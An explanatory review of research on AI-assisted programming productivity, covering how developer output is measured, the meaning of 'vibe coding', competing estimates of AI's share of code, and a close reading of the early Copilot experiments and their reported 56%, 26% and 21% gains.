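# Conflicting claims about AI-assisted programming and how newcomers can judge them

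## What is disputed and how software work is measured

AI-assisted programming means writing software with help from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models produce code much as they produce prose, and software developers were among the first workers to use them on a large scale. How much these tools speed up the work matters to the companies that pay for them and to anyone deciding whether to learn programming. Researchers have been measuring this since 2022, and their results differ widely.

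*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that programmers with an AI tool finished a task in 56% less time than programmers without one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the second experiment, asked 349 technical workers to estimate how much faster AI made them, and the median estimate was three times as fast.

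*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes the evidence on productivity as "most contradictory at first reading", but these three results have very little in common. The first comes from freelancers who were timed writing one toy program from scratch in 2022. The 19% figure comes from people who had worked on the same large projects for years and did real tasks on those projects with the tools of early 2025. The threefold figure is an opinion, collected in early 2026, about whole jobs and whatever tools each person used. Each result could be accurate for what was measured. Knowing how software is made makes those measurements easier to understand.

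### From a request to a release

Suppose a user of a budgeting program asks for a button that exports a month's spending to a spreadsheet. On GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, the request becomes an issue, a short description of work to do. A manager can count the issues opened and closed.

A developer takes on the issue and creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main program undisturbed. The developer then writes the code, and the number of lines written is the oldest measure of software work. The developer saves the work in commits. Each commit is a set of changes with a description, and the developer can later undo it as a unit. GitHub advises developers to give each self-contained change its own commit, so that renaming a variable goes in one and adding tests goes in another. A developer who puts both changes in a single commit does the same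 work, but the commit count is half as high.

When the button works, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others review before it joins the main program. Automatic checks run, and a colleague reads the code. The colleague perhaps asks what happens in a month with no spending, and the developer adds another commit to handle that case. At this stage, researchers can count pull requests, review comments and the hours until approval. Then someone merges the change into the main program. As Becker and colleagues point out, some projects review in depth and others merge with no review at all, so a merged pull request is a much stronger sign of quality in some projects than in others.

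The user who asked for the button still has to wait for a release, which is a numbered version of the program that users can get. GitHub's *About releases* describes releases as "deployable software iterations", and one release may include many merged changes. After a release, downloads, ratings and complaints can also be counted.

Companies that run software on their own servers often track deployments, which are the times they put new code into live use. Harvey lists five measures for this stage in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three describe throughput, which generally means the number of units of work finished in a period. They are the time from commit to live use, the frequency of deployments, and the time to recover from a failed deployment. The other two describe instability: the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned responses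 to an incident.

Measures further along this line are closer to something a user would notice, but they are harder to credit to one person or one tool. That is probably why so many claims about AI rest on the early steps, where numbers are plentiful and easy to raise. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a tutorial by the programming teacher Greg Wilson, retells a story from the early 1980s, when Apple tracked lines of code. The programmer Bill Atkinson replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster method, and reported his output as minus 2,000. The tutorial also cites a field study of 20 developers in which coding took up about a quarter of the working day. A tool that cut their coding time to zero would free about two hours of an eight-hour day.

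Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, conclude that nobody should judge a developer or a team by counts of activity alone. A rise in commits may come from better tools or from people working late to get around a bad plan, and the count doesn't show which. They recommend combining several kinds of measures, including at least one based on what developers report about their experience.

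### Three generations of tools

"AI" has referred to rather different tools over the years of these studies. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) divide them into three generations.

An autocomplete tool suggests the next lines while the developer types. The developer remains the author and accepts or ignores each suggestion. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first such tool to be widely used, and the 56% result is for this tool. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and many developers began to copy code back and forth between a chatbot and their editor. In September 2023, Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with AI features, brought the chat into the editor.

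Interactive agents began to spread in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the developer watches and approves. Examples include Cursor's agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Participants in the trial that found a slowdown mostly used Cursor, at the very beginning of this period.

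Autonomous agents work unattended. GitHub introduced its own on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a remote machine and submits a pull request. Demirer and colleagues call the two kinds of agent "sync" and "async", terms that appear often in the literature. The two kinds overlap, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the person supervises.

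These differences affect the counts as well as the speed. With an autocomplete tool, a person still makes every commit and pull request, while an autonomous agent makes them itself. "Pull requests per developer" therefore counted people's own work in 2022, but by 2026 it also includes pull requests that agents produced and people have to check.

### Where the figures come from

In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so that other differences average out. Peng and colleagues randomized people, giving Copilot to some freelancers and not to others. Becker and colleagues randomized tasks, using a simulated coin flip for each one, so every developer worked both with and without AI. Randomization is the best protection against confusing the effect of AI with the effect of talent or easy work. But trials are expensive, tend to be small, and require people who will agree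 to work without AI when assigned to do so.

Most companies compare the months before and after they bought the tools. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) objects that other things can change in that time, giving the example of a company that also hired twelve engineers and changed its cloud provider between January and June. A difference-in-differences study deals with this by comparing the change in a group that adopted AI with the change over the same period in a group that did not. If adopters go from 10 merged pull requests a week to 16, while a similar team without AI goes from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is 3 extra pull requests a week, since the other 3 would probably have come anyway.

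The "probably" is needed because the method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without AI, and people who choose to adopt a new tool are seldom typical. Third Bit cites a two-year study of a large IT organisation in which the developers who took up Copilot were already more active than their colleagues before it arrived. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. Subtracting each group's starting level corrects for a constant head start, but not for a lead that was already growing. Demirer and colleagues therefore check that adopters and non-adopters were following similar trends beforehand. They also take each comparison developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who look like non-adopters today are using AI privately.

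Telemetry, the records of activity that tools log automatically, can supply data for any of these designs. It is cheap to collect and covers enormous numbers of people. On its own, it shows what developers did with AI but not what they would have done without it. Epoch AI, a research group, faced this problem when it used AI models to estimate how long an unassisted engineer would have needed for work done with Codex. It treats the estimate as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers "would build less, or build differently". METR (2026) gave a similar warning about an analysis of logs from seven of its own staff, which estimated their time savings on AI-assisted tasks at 1.5 to 13 times.

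A self-report is a person's own estimate of how much AI helps. Surveys can cover parts of a job that logs don't record, but people are bad at judging how long the work would have taken without AI. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment underestimated how much it helped, while the developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Benchmarks leave out the human worker. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers give to an AI system and score, often automatically. Understanding AI explains that for one well-known set, METR hired programmers and timed them on each task, which allows statements such as "this model can do tasks that take a person three hours". Such results are good evidence of what the model can do, but little evidence of the productivity of a developer who has to find the task, explain it and check the result.

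Another kind of evidence is the case study, a detailed account of one project, often written by the person who did it. One success proves that something is possible, which is sometimes the point in dispute. It doesn't show how often that happens, because people are more likely to write up successes than failures, and hardly anyone repeats a project without AI for comparison.

### What a confidence interval tells

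Programmers work at very different speeds. Third Bit cites an experiment in which 73 professionals took between 0.6 and 63 hours to solve the same problem. With variation this large, the average of a small group depends heavily on who is in it, so careful researchers publish a range along with their best estimate.

The usual range is the 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the 19% slowdown, METR (2026) gives an interval from 2% to 39% more time. This only just excludes zero, so the data are evidence of some slowdown, but its size is very uncertain. Ten of the same developers joined a later trial, where they took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Because that interval includes zero, the data are consistent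 with no effect, but it would be a mistake to report them as showing that AI made no difference, since they are also consistent with a large gain or a modest loss.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. If the most enthusiastic AI users stay out of a trial, as METR believes happened in its later trial, the whole interval shifts, but its width does not reflect the shift.

### Percentages, multiples and counts

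Some of the disagreement is only notation. Becker and colleagues define their result as the average time with AI, divided by the average time without it, minus one. Call this *S*. A task that takes 19% longer has *S* = 0.19, and one that takes half as long has *S* = −0.5. The speed multiple, meaning how many times as fast the work goes, is then

speed multiple = 1 / (1 + *S*).

| Result as stated | Time for the same work | Speed multiple |
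|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time | 44.2% of the original | 2.26 |
| 19% more time | 119% | 0.84 |
| "3x as fast" | 33% (67% less) | 3 |
| "10x as fast" | 10% (90% less) | 10 |
| 26% more tasks | unknown | unknown |

Peng and colleagues wrote that their Copilot group was "55.8% faster", meaning that it took 55.8% less time. The average times were 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, so the group worked at well over twice the speed. Many readers will take "55.8% faster" to mean 1.558 times as fast, which would save only 36% of the time. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that they use "speedup" just as loosely, since the word properly refers to a rate and they report a change in time.

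Multiples also make differences between large time savings look bigger. Going from 80% to 90% less time doubles the multiple from 5 to 10, but saves only six more minutes on a task that once took an hour. The confidence interval for the Copilot result runs from 21% to 89% less time, or from about 1.3 to about 9 as a multiple.

The last row of the table has no conversion because it is based on a count. Demirer and colleagues cite a gain of roughly 26% in the number of tasks completed, from field experiments with autocomplete tools. If everyone worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, 26% more tasks would mean about 21% less time for each. But the count can also rise because people work longer or split one task into two.

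Even a correct speedup multiple depends on which tasks are counted. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents, which take an hour each, and half on pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but does not change the time for a document. Before AI, the engineer produced 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. The same work takes 4.8 hours with AI, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast on the old tasks. But the engineer still splits the day evenly and now produces 4 documents and 4 pull requests. That would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is 3 times as fast on the new tasks.

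Both figures are speed gains, which measure how much less time a given set of tasks takes. The value gain, which measures how much more useful work a person produces when free to choose the tasks, lies between them. For this example, METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. The value gain is then 2.24 times. An engineer who reports working "three times as fast" would be right about those 24 hours of work, but 16 of them went into pull requests that nobody would have written without AI.

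## "Vibe coding" and the share of code written by AI: terms that mislead newcomers

Most newcomers come across AI-assisted programming in headlines, which often mention "vibe coding" or a percentage, as in "AI writes 90% of our code". People use "vibe coding" for two quite different ways of working, and they calculate the percentage in ways that can give very different results for the same code.

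### What "vibe coding" means

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on February 2, 2025. He described a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He told Cursor's AI what he wanted, often by voice, accepted every change without reading it, and pasted error messages back in until they went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". According to the research review *Vibe Coding*, the post drew about 4.5 million views, and Collins English Dictionary made the term its Word of the Year for 2025. Karpathy later called the post a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet" in a retrospective reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026).

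The meaning of "vibe coding" began to broaden within weeks. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison complained that people were applying the term to all code written with AI. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, argued that if an AI wrote the code but you have reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and could explain to someone else how it works, you are doing ordinary software development. The looser use prevailed anyway, and eleven months later Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, called "vibe coding" a "suitcase term" that people used for anything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process with human oversight.

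By then Karpathy had proposed "agentic engineering" as the name for the disciplined kind. The developer directs agents that write nearly all the code and is responsible for overseeing them. An article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, confusingly also called *Vibe Coding*, uses "agentic programming" for much the same thing. It describes programmers who may never write another line themselves but still review the code and care how it is organised.

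In both practices, a person may type no code. The difference is whether anyone reads it, and the names don't make this clear, because "agentic" refers to the tool. The review describes a developer, Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred Codex agents at once on a single program and didn't stop to read what they wrote. By Willison's test he was vibe coding, though few people have used agents more heavily.

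Praise and blame for "vibe coding" can therefore be about different things. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* has a category called "Vibe coding / creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code", and 62% rated AI tools very or extremely effective for it. The article on Fowler's site warns that vibe-coded applications can expose sensitive information, including credentials that attackers could use. Sonar's category includes a developer who let an agent write a new program and then checked every line, while the warning is about programs that nobody has read. A newcomer who misses this difference could easily conclude that the experts disagree. Suppose an agent adds the export button to the budgeting program and leaves the database password in a file that any visitor can open. A developer who reads the change has a good chance of noticing, but one who only clicks the button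 will see only that the export works.

The ambiguity matters most when the term appears in a rule. The review reports that the Rust programming language project has banned "vibecoded" contributions. A beginner who used an agent and checked all of its work would need to know which meaning the rule uses.

### How people count AI's share

Suppose a developer merges two pull requests in a week. An agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in the first, and the developer wrote all 100 lines in the second. The agent also wrote a 300-line script that the developer ran once and deleted. AI wrote 40% of the merged lines and 76% of all the lines, including the script, and it helped write 50% of the pull requests. Someone reporting on that week could correctly cite any of these percentages.

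Companies that sold autocomplete tools counted suggestions. One such measure divides the characters that developers accept from the AI by all the characters they accept or type. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) announced that Copilot was behind an average of 46% of a developer's code, up from 27% at its launch. This applied only to people who used Copilot. Accepted suggestions also may not survive, since developers often change them. The fact-checking site Lenz quotes a March 2023 statement by Microsoft, GitHub's owner, that about 40% of the code Copilot users checked in was "AI-generated and unmodified". This count is stricter, which may be why it is lower.

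Another approach is to count labels. Some agents sign their commits, and the Linux kernel project requires contributors to tag AI-assisted work. Labels are easy to search for, but the count misses AI-assisted work that isn't labeled. A pull request with one AI-written line also counts the same as one written entirely by an agent.

Some figures are closer to impressions than counts. In April 2025, headlines reported that AI wrote 30% of Microsoft's code. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories and "some of our projects". *Is 30% of Microsoft's Code Really AI-Generated?*, a blog post that goes back to the recording, questions how Microsoft could know, since code carries no obvious sign of who wrote it. Individuals can be surer about their own work. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their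 code*, reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code and is far from a typical developer, had written no code himself for more than two months.

Estimates of AI's share of code depend as much on whose code is counted as on how it is counted, so two very different figures from 2026 could both be right. In a survey of 400 engineers by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

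### Anthropic's 90%

Even within one company, the share of code written by AI can depend on which code is counted. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked about all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

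Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI wrote nearer 50% of the lines merged across the company at the time, though the share might have been close to 90% if it included every script of any use, even those that people ran only once. Redwood, an AI safety research group, based this partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic later drew the same distinction in *When AI builds itself*, which puts Claude's share of the code merged in May 2026 at more than 80%. A footnote explains that the leadership's public estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% conservative, because the records miss some of Claude's work and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* has the larger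 number in its headline and the 80% for production code further down, so a reader who stops at the headline will probably assume that the 90% refers to the company's products.

### The study in *Science*

The best independent estimate comes from analysing code rather than companies' records. In *Science*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. Functions are named blocks of code that each do one job.

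To train the classifier, the researchers needed functions whose origin they knew. For human code, they mostly used functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. They then had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did similar things, one written by a person and one by an AI. On functions it had not seen before, the classifier scored 0.96 on a standard scale, which means that, given a random AI function and a random human function, it would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

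The researchers then applied it to 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by about 160,000 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States. The estimates were 23% to 24% for Germany and France, and 20% for India.

To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's commits across quarters and removed changes that affected everyone at once. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The whole gain came from experienced developers, for whom the increase was 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain, although they used AI more. People new to GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

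The 3.6% estimate may be too low, because the classifier makes mistakes, and random errors in measuring AI use tend to shrink the estimated effect. Daniotti and colleagues calculate that earlier experiments, which mostly measured tasks rather than commits, would imply a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at the same level of use. The estimate could also be too high, since a developer may turn to AI in the same quarter in which they start a busy new project. The 2025 preprint *Who is using AI to code?*, an earlier version of the study, describes a placebo test using data from the years before AI tools existed. Any code the classifier attributes to AI in those years must be a mistake, and those mistakes did not predict how much people produced, which makes it less likely that the classifier was simply picking up the style of productive programmers. The test can't rule out the effect of busy projects, and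 the preprint describes the design as "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

Even the top of the range from the experiments is about half the 29% share. The study covers public Python projects and ends before interactive agents spread, so it doesn't show what either number would be today.

Anthropic says that Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits until Claude Code appeared in February 2025. If this figure measured the same thing as the classifier's estimate for American Python programmers, engineers at a leading AI company would have been using AI far less than the average programmer in that group. Anthropic's records probably missed code that engineers had copied from a chatbot, which a classifier can still detect.

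### Where "41% of all code" comes from

The claim that AI generates 41% of all code has circulated longer than any of these. EliteBrains' *AI-Generated Code Stats 2026* (2026), a page by a company that sells coding tests, still repeated it in November 2026 without giving a source.

The earliest traceable version of the claim comes from Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI. Goldman Sachs' account of his appearance at a 2023 symposium in London, *Stability AI CEO says AI will prove more disruptive than the pandemic*, reports that he said 41% of all new code on GitHub was AI-generated, but gives no source for the figure. Agarwal's (2023) news summary, *AI will replace programmers in 5 years*, repeated the remark on April 1, 2023, so he must have made it by then.

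Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, says that Mostaque applied GitHub's figure for Copilot users to everyone. That is plausible, as GitHub had published a figure of 46% in February and Microsoft one of 40% in March. But neither number is 41%, Dubach offers no evidence for the link, and the 41% figure can be traced no further back than a remark at a conference.

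The remark was almost certainly wrong at the time. Nearly two years later, the *Science* study put the share at 29% in the United States, the highest of the six countries it covered. As people have repeated the claim, they have broadened it from new code on GitHub to "all code", which would include decades of older programs. There doesn't seem to be a good replacement figure for late 2026. Dubach prefers 26.9%, which the analytics company DX measured in production code across 4.2 million developers. But with Google at 75% and Anthropic above 80%, AI's share of new code may be rising too fast for any such figure to stay accurate.

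### Why 90% of the code is not ten times the work

If AI writes 90% of the code, developers don't necessarily have only a tenth of the work left or work ten times as fast. That would follow if they did nothing but write code, the AI's code took none of their time, and the total amount of code stayed the same.

Writing code took up about a quarter of the day in the field study that Third Bit cites. If a share *c* of working time goes into writing code, and AI takes over a share *p* of that writing at no cost in time, then

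speed multiple = 1 / (1 − *c* × *p*).

With *c* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the multiple is 1.29. If describing and checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing it would have taken, the multiple drops to 1.13.

AI also changes how much code gets written. A developer might still write their usual 100 lines a day by hand while an agent adds 900 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. AI's share is then 90%, but the gain is only the value of those 900 lines. Mainly for this reason, Redwood Research guesses that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive.

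A reader of that post objected that the argument works for throwaway scripts but not for merged code. The reader argued that good teams hold developers responsible for what they submit, so merged code should still be worth having, and expected a gain of at least fourfold. This is a fair point and another reason to ask which lines a percentage covers. But review can only establish that a change is sound, so a well-made tool that few people need will pass and add little value.

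Anthropic has published a share and a change in output side by side. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* states that its teams wrote 70% to 90% of their code with Claude Code's assistance, and that merged pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67% as use of the tool grew. By the tempting arithmetic, output should have risen to between three and ten times its old level. The actual count was 1.67 times as high. (The company later reported an eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer, which it calls an overstatement of the productivity gain.)

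The share can also understate what AI contributes. A developer may spend an hour finding a bug with a chatbot's help and then fix one line by hand. AI's share of that code is zero, even if finding the bug would have taken all day without it.

### What jargon does to readers

Research on scientific jargon gives some reason to doubt that a glossary would solve most of this problem. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 650 adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, either full of specialist terms or with the same content in everyday words. Those who read the jargon found the text harder to process, even when they could call up a definition of each term. This difficulty was associated with feeling less like the kind of person who belongs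 in science, and with reporting less interest and less understanding. A 2019 paper from the same project, by Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, linked the difficulty to seeing the technologies as riskier and supporting them less.

These experiments measured how people felt about what they had read, and the readers had no particular need to learn the subject. Someone who wants to become a programmer has to learn what a commit is, and will probably put more effort into understanding a definition than a volunteer in an online study. Still, the results are a reason to write "nobody read the code" rather than "vibe-coded" with a definition.

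"Vibe coding" and "41% of code" may also mislead in a different way from the terms in those paragraphs. "Tremor reduction" looks technical, so readers know they are missing something, whereas a percentage of code looks self-explanatory and few people will look for its definition. There is little direct evidence of this. Osmani writes that the loose use of "vibe coding" is causing "real confusion", but he is an experienced engineer describing what he sees around him. No experiment seems to have asked beginners what they take these expressions to mean.

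## The early Copilot experiments: 56, 26 and 21 percent

The claim that AI makes programmers 55% faster comes from an experiment that ended in June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. People still repeat it as if it were current, for example in the headline of Chen's *7 AI Tools Engineers Use to Ship Code 55% Faster* (2026). Researchers still cite it too, as in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026).

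Two other randomized experiments with early tools produced the well-known figures of a 26% rise in completed tasks at three companies and a time saving of about 21% on one task at Google. All three experiments tested tools that suggest or rewrite code inside the developer's editor, and none tested an agent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%, and that the cumulative gain reached 180% with both kinds of agent. The early figures are therefore a poor guide to how current tools affect coding activity.

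### A toy web server

Peng and colleagues recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Both groups could search the web as usual. Participants had six years of coding experience on average, and most came from India and Pakistan.

Every participant had to write the core of a web server, a program that sends a page to any browser that asks for it, in JavaScript. The server had to read a request, return the right file, and return an error code if the file didn't exist or the request made no sense. It didn't have to handle real network traffic, and the instructions called it a "toy". Participants could see twelve automatic tests, and timing stopped when their code passed all of them. Those who finished within half an hour earned $160, while those who took more than two and a half hours earned $20.

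The 56% is the reduction in the average time taken to pass those twelve tests, counting only the people who passed them. The average was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, and the interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%.

Only 35 people in each group finished, which is 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the other. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the finishers in the two groups were alike. If Copilot kept some slow programmers from giving up, their times raised the Copilot average and the experiment understated the gain, but if it led slow programmers to give up sooner, the experiment overstated it. The difference in completion rates is small and could easily be due to chance, so it probably doesn't explain much of the 90-minute gap in average times.

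A more serious objection is that the task was unlike daily work. *AI Tools and Software Engineering*, a teaching page, criticizes studies of Copilot for using isolated tasks rather than sustained work on real codebases. The criticism fits this experiment, because participants did not have to understand existing code, work out what a customer wanted, or answer a reviewer's questions. A small web server is also a common exercise, so the model had probably learned from many similar programs. Peng and colleagues warn that the gains may vary across tasks, and they did not examine the quality of the code. Their result is good evidence that an autocomplete tool could greatly speed up a small, well-specified job, but weak evidence about its effect over a working week.

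As people repeated the figure, they changed what it meant. GitHub's *Research* (2024), a company blog post about a later trial at Accenture, states that Copilot helps developers code "up to 55% faster", which turns an average into a maximum. DevClass' *GitHub research reports high Copilot satisfaction from enterprise devs* (2024) then presented the 55% as a finding of the Accenture trial, although GitHub had credited it to earlier laboratory studies. Chen's headline describes engineers "shipping" code faster, but nobody in the experiment released anything.

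### Pull requests at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, avoided artificial tasks by following 4,867 developers through their normal jobs. Three companies used chance to decide who would get Copilot first:

- Microsoft invited about half of its participating developers by email, starting in September 2022. It drew some of them individually and others as whole teams.
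- Accenture, a consulting firm, ran its trial in Southeast Asia from July 2023. It drew individuals, offered them training, and asked managers to encourage them to use the tool.
- A large electronics manufacturer, which the study does not name, gave everyone access over several weeks in autumn 2023 and randomized the order in which teams received it.

The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

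| Company | Developers analysed | Change in weekly pull requests among Copilot users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% more | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |

Only Microsoft's interval excludes zero. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft accounts for almost two-thirds of it, even though the manufacturer employed most of the developers. The latest version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, published in *Management Science*, keeps the 26% figure and adds to its summary that "results vary across experiments".

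The percentages also apply to small numbers. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27% gain is about one extra pull request a month. At Accenture the average was 0.13, and an 18% gain would be about one extra every ten months. Cui and colleagues explain that Accenture's developers change their clients' live code, and each change must pass several stages of review. They also suggest that Copilot may have been less useful there because client work probably uses less common programming languages more often. But three companies are too few to test such explanations.

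#### Using Copilot and being offered it

The 26% applies to people who took up Copilot because of the trial, and many of those invited did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%.

To avoid a selection effect, Cui and colleagues did not compare users with non-users but started from the random offer. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who had the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests than those who didn't. Their estimates imply that the offer raised use by about 18 percentage points on average over this period. If the offer affected output only by getting people to use Copilot, the effect on each user was

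3.9% / 0.18 = 22%.

The 27% in the table comes from the same kind of calculation, but it also includes later weeks and gives more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

For Microsoft and Accenture together, the estimated effect of offering developers Copilot, whether or not they used it, was 4.7% more pull requests, with an interval from about 2% fewer to 12% more. A manager who bought licences in 2022 and let developers decide whether to use them should have expected roughly this effect, not 26%. Cui and colleagues point out that far more developers use such tools now, which makes the effect on users the better guide for a company where nearly everyone has adopted them.

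The 26% estimate depends somewhat on the method of analysis. It gives more weight to weeks in which the two groups' Copilot use differed more. This is sound because weeks with equal use provide little information about Copilot's effect. If all weeks count equally, the combined estimate falls to 19% and its interval includes zero. Accenture had also started an earlier trial but abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimate was 39% fewer pull requests, though it is extremely uncertain. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

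#### What counts as one task

The "tasks" in the headline result are pull requests, which developers can split into smaller ones. Random assignment does not rule this out as an explanation for the increase, because Copilot itself may change how people divide their work. Cui and colleagues reply that each company's conventions probably keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 27% and commits by 18%, which would mean about 7% fewer commits in each pull request. This is consistent with some splitting, but both estimates are too uncertain to establish it.

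The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, which could mean better code, although smaller changes are also easier to approve. At Accenture, developers built their programs (turned the code into a form that can run) far more often, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. InfoQ's *Study Shows AI Coding Assistant Improves Developer Productivity* (2024) nevertheless reported the 26% as an "increase in productivity", without mentioning pull requests in that sentence.

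#### Who gained most

Microsoft's newer employees seemed to benefit more. Those with below-median tenure completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% for those who had been there longer. By grade, the increase was 40% for junior employees and 7% for senior ones. In the main analysis, both differences could be due to chance.

The effect of the offer differed more clearly. Newer employees who had the offer completed 15% more pull requests, while longer-serving ones completed 5% fewer. Some of this gap may come from newer employees being more willing to adopt Copilot and keep using it. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains for less experienced programmers, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. At Microsoft, "newer" employees are those below a cutoff somewhere between two and four years at the company, so the result is not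 about beginners.

### A realistic task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) went back to timing a single task but made it more like real work. In the summer of 2024, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a service that records messages from an invented product. The engineers started with ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code. They had to navigate Google's internal systems, edit several kinds of file, and get the tests to pass. Half of them, chosen at random, used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a tool that changes code in response to a written request.

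The average time was 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a saving of 16%. The better-known 21% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the engineers, such as their seniority and how many hours a day they code. Its interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it just includes zero. The unadjusted comparison was statistically significant. The 21% is a rather uncertain estimate of the time saved on one task of about two hours.

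Even this task was tidier than most real work. It had to fit into three hours and had a definite end, whereas Paradis and colleagues observe that real problems often have no obvious or final solution.

They also say that their estimate is in line with the 26% from the three companies. If hours and task sizes stay the same, the two figures match almost perfectly, but only if the rest of the job doesn't grow when a developer finishes more tasks. If coding is a quarter of the work and every extra pull request needs its own planning, discussion and review, a 21% cut in coding time would raise output by less than 6%, so the close match could easily be a coincidence.

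Paradis and colleagues think the saving was so much smaller than 56% mainly because Upwork freelancers are a more varied group than Google engineers. The task also changed, from writing a new program to modifying an existing one, so it's hard to separate the two explanations. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the setting matters. It combines 14 productivity studies and expresses each gain relative to the normal variation in the results. The average gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, whose code is public. The last two were not statistically different from zero. The company average may be a little low because, for the three-company study, Maier and colleagues used commits, which rose less than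 pull requests.

The Google result doesn't settle who benefits most from AI. More senior engineers seemed to gain more, the reverse of the pattern at Microsoft, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial that found a slowdown a year later also involved experienced developers.

### Does it matter who paid?

All three studies have authors who worked for companies with an interest in the results. Three of the four authors on the Peng study worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. Two of the three-company study's six authors work for Microsoft, and the companies ran the trials with Microsoft. Everyone on the Google study works for Google. They tested their own team's tools, which outsiders can't use, and acknowledge that this is a risk they couldn't fully remove.

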